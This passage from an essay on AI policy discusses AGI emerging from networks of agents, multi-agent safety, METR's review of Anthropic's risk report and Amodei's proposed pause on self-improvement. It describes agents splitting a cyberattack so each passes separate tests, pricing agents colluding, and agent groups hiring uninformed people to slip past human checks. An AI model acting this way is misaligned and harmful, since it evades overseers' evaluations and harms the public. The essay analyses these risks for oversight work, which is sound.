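Tomašev and colleagues expect such groups to develop mainly because they are cheap. A leading model costs too much for most tasks, and a specialized one may remain slightly cheaper even if prices fall. Shared communication standards help agents find and use each other's skills. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and general intelligence will take longer to emerge. Such a network could produce general intelligence without anyone intending it, so there may be no one watching for it.

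Testing each agent separately could miss the danger. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps and each of five agents can do only a different one. Every agent scores 20% on a test of the whole attack and looks harmless, but together they can carry it out. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can, across a wide range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Even then, there might be no clear moment when a group becomes an AGI. A better program for dividing up tasks could also suddenly make an existing network much more capable.

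Making each agent safe doesn't make the group safe either, as *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) argues. For example, pricing agents that each obey their instructions could still settle on high prices together, and it would be hard to say who was responsible. Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of defence, starting with agent markets kept separate from the open internet and real financial systems. People would check the agents' outputs before they affected anything outside those markets. That would make the agents safer but also slower, and companies want agents largely because they act quickly without much checking.

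The connections between agents have one advantage for oversight, which is that the messages they carry are often in ordinary language that people and monitoring programs can read. The vectors inside a single network are much harder to interpret.

A serious objection to both Drexler's picture and the patchwork hypothesis is that single general agents may be more competitive. Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that a system allowed to act for itself avoids the delay of waiting for people and can learn better by choosing its own data and experiments. The experiments on joining vision and language partly support the objection, since separate parts often worked together poorly. General models have also taken over many jobs that once needed specialized ones.

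A general agent can also be part of a group. Kimi K2.5 divides tasks among helper models, and Tomašev and colleagues note that many agents in a network may be copies of one model. As of late 2026, teams of general agents look more likely than either a single machine or a market of narrow services. Testing the underlying model would reveal many of a team's abilities in advance, but not what its members could do by working together for weeks.

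### People as a check

Lists of dangerous abilities leave out the protection that comes from needing people to do the work. A large harmful project has usually needed many participants, some of whom may refuse, warn others or work slowly. A company that wanted to hide a reckless experiment, for example, would need engineers to run it. If machines could do all the work, that protection would disappear, even if none of them could design a pathogen.

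This is a good argument for keeping a word for machines that can do everything people do. Such a word also covers dangers that nobody has listed. Its definition should be close to that of high-level machine intelligence, or of what Hendrycks and colleagues call replacement AI, which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. Their definition of AGI isn't enough, because a machine could match a well-educated adult and still depend on experts, technicians and cleaners.

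However, people will probably stop being needed in some kinds of work long before others. A laboratory might still need a plumber after it no longer needs researchers, but the plumber would not limit what the laboratory trained. For AI research, "recursive AI" identifies the important point more precisely than "AGI" does.

AI agents may also need people who can't act as a check on them. Tomašev and colleagues consider a group of agents that sets its own objectives and hires people only for narrow jobs. A courier who carries a sealed box, for example, is necessary to the plan but doesn't know what the plan is. People are a safeguard only if they understand the work and have the authority to stop it.

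### What the concepts change in practice

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how a safety argument can depend on abilities without mentioning AGI. In the report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers don't want, was low because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe unknown misalignment was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had much less confidence in the alignment training and the safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

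This kind of argument stops holding as models improve. The reviewers also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic lists hidden abilities and sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, a company needs to know when that is no longer true, and this is becoming both more important and more difficult.

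Dario Amodei's proposals are an attempt to gain time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies had to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

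The speed limit would be an initial wait of 60 to 90 days after a company develops a much more capable model. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company couldn't use the model during the wait to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Amodei also wants regulators to block models that pass certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He would let an agency such as CAISSI, the US government's main AI agency, set the thresholds.

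The wait would matter more as research sped up. If a new generation of models takes six months to develop, a 90-day wait keeps the newest model out of the first half of the work on its successor, though older models can still help. If development took only two months, the wait would outlast it, and no model could help build its immediate successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, points out that the wait Anthropic has adopted lasts only 14 days.

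David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep others out. He adds that nothing in the plan ensures that the officials in charge act well.

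The objection is weaker against the wait than against the thresholds. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, and the wait would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model, since by his own account American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But the thresholds don't exist yet, and the companies that know most about measuring these abilities would strongly influence them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries about the opposite, that companies could easily game the required risk assessments and that audits might have no force.

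Two other critics, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, which Casar describes as AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. This directly addresses loss of human control. But a regulator would have to judge whether people could control a system before anyone built it, and current tests can't reliably establish that even for existing models.

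A waiting period is much easier to apply, because someone only has to judge that one model is much more capable than the last. It may still be too short for outsiders to learn what they need to know. The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR's two reviews of it appeared 97 and 113 days after that date. Placing evaluators inside the companies, another of Amodei's five principles, might make reviews quicker.
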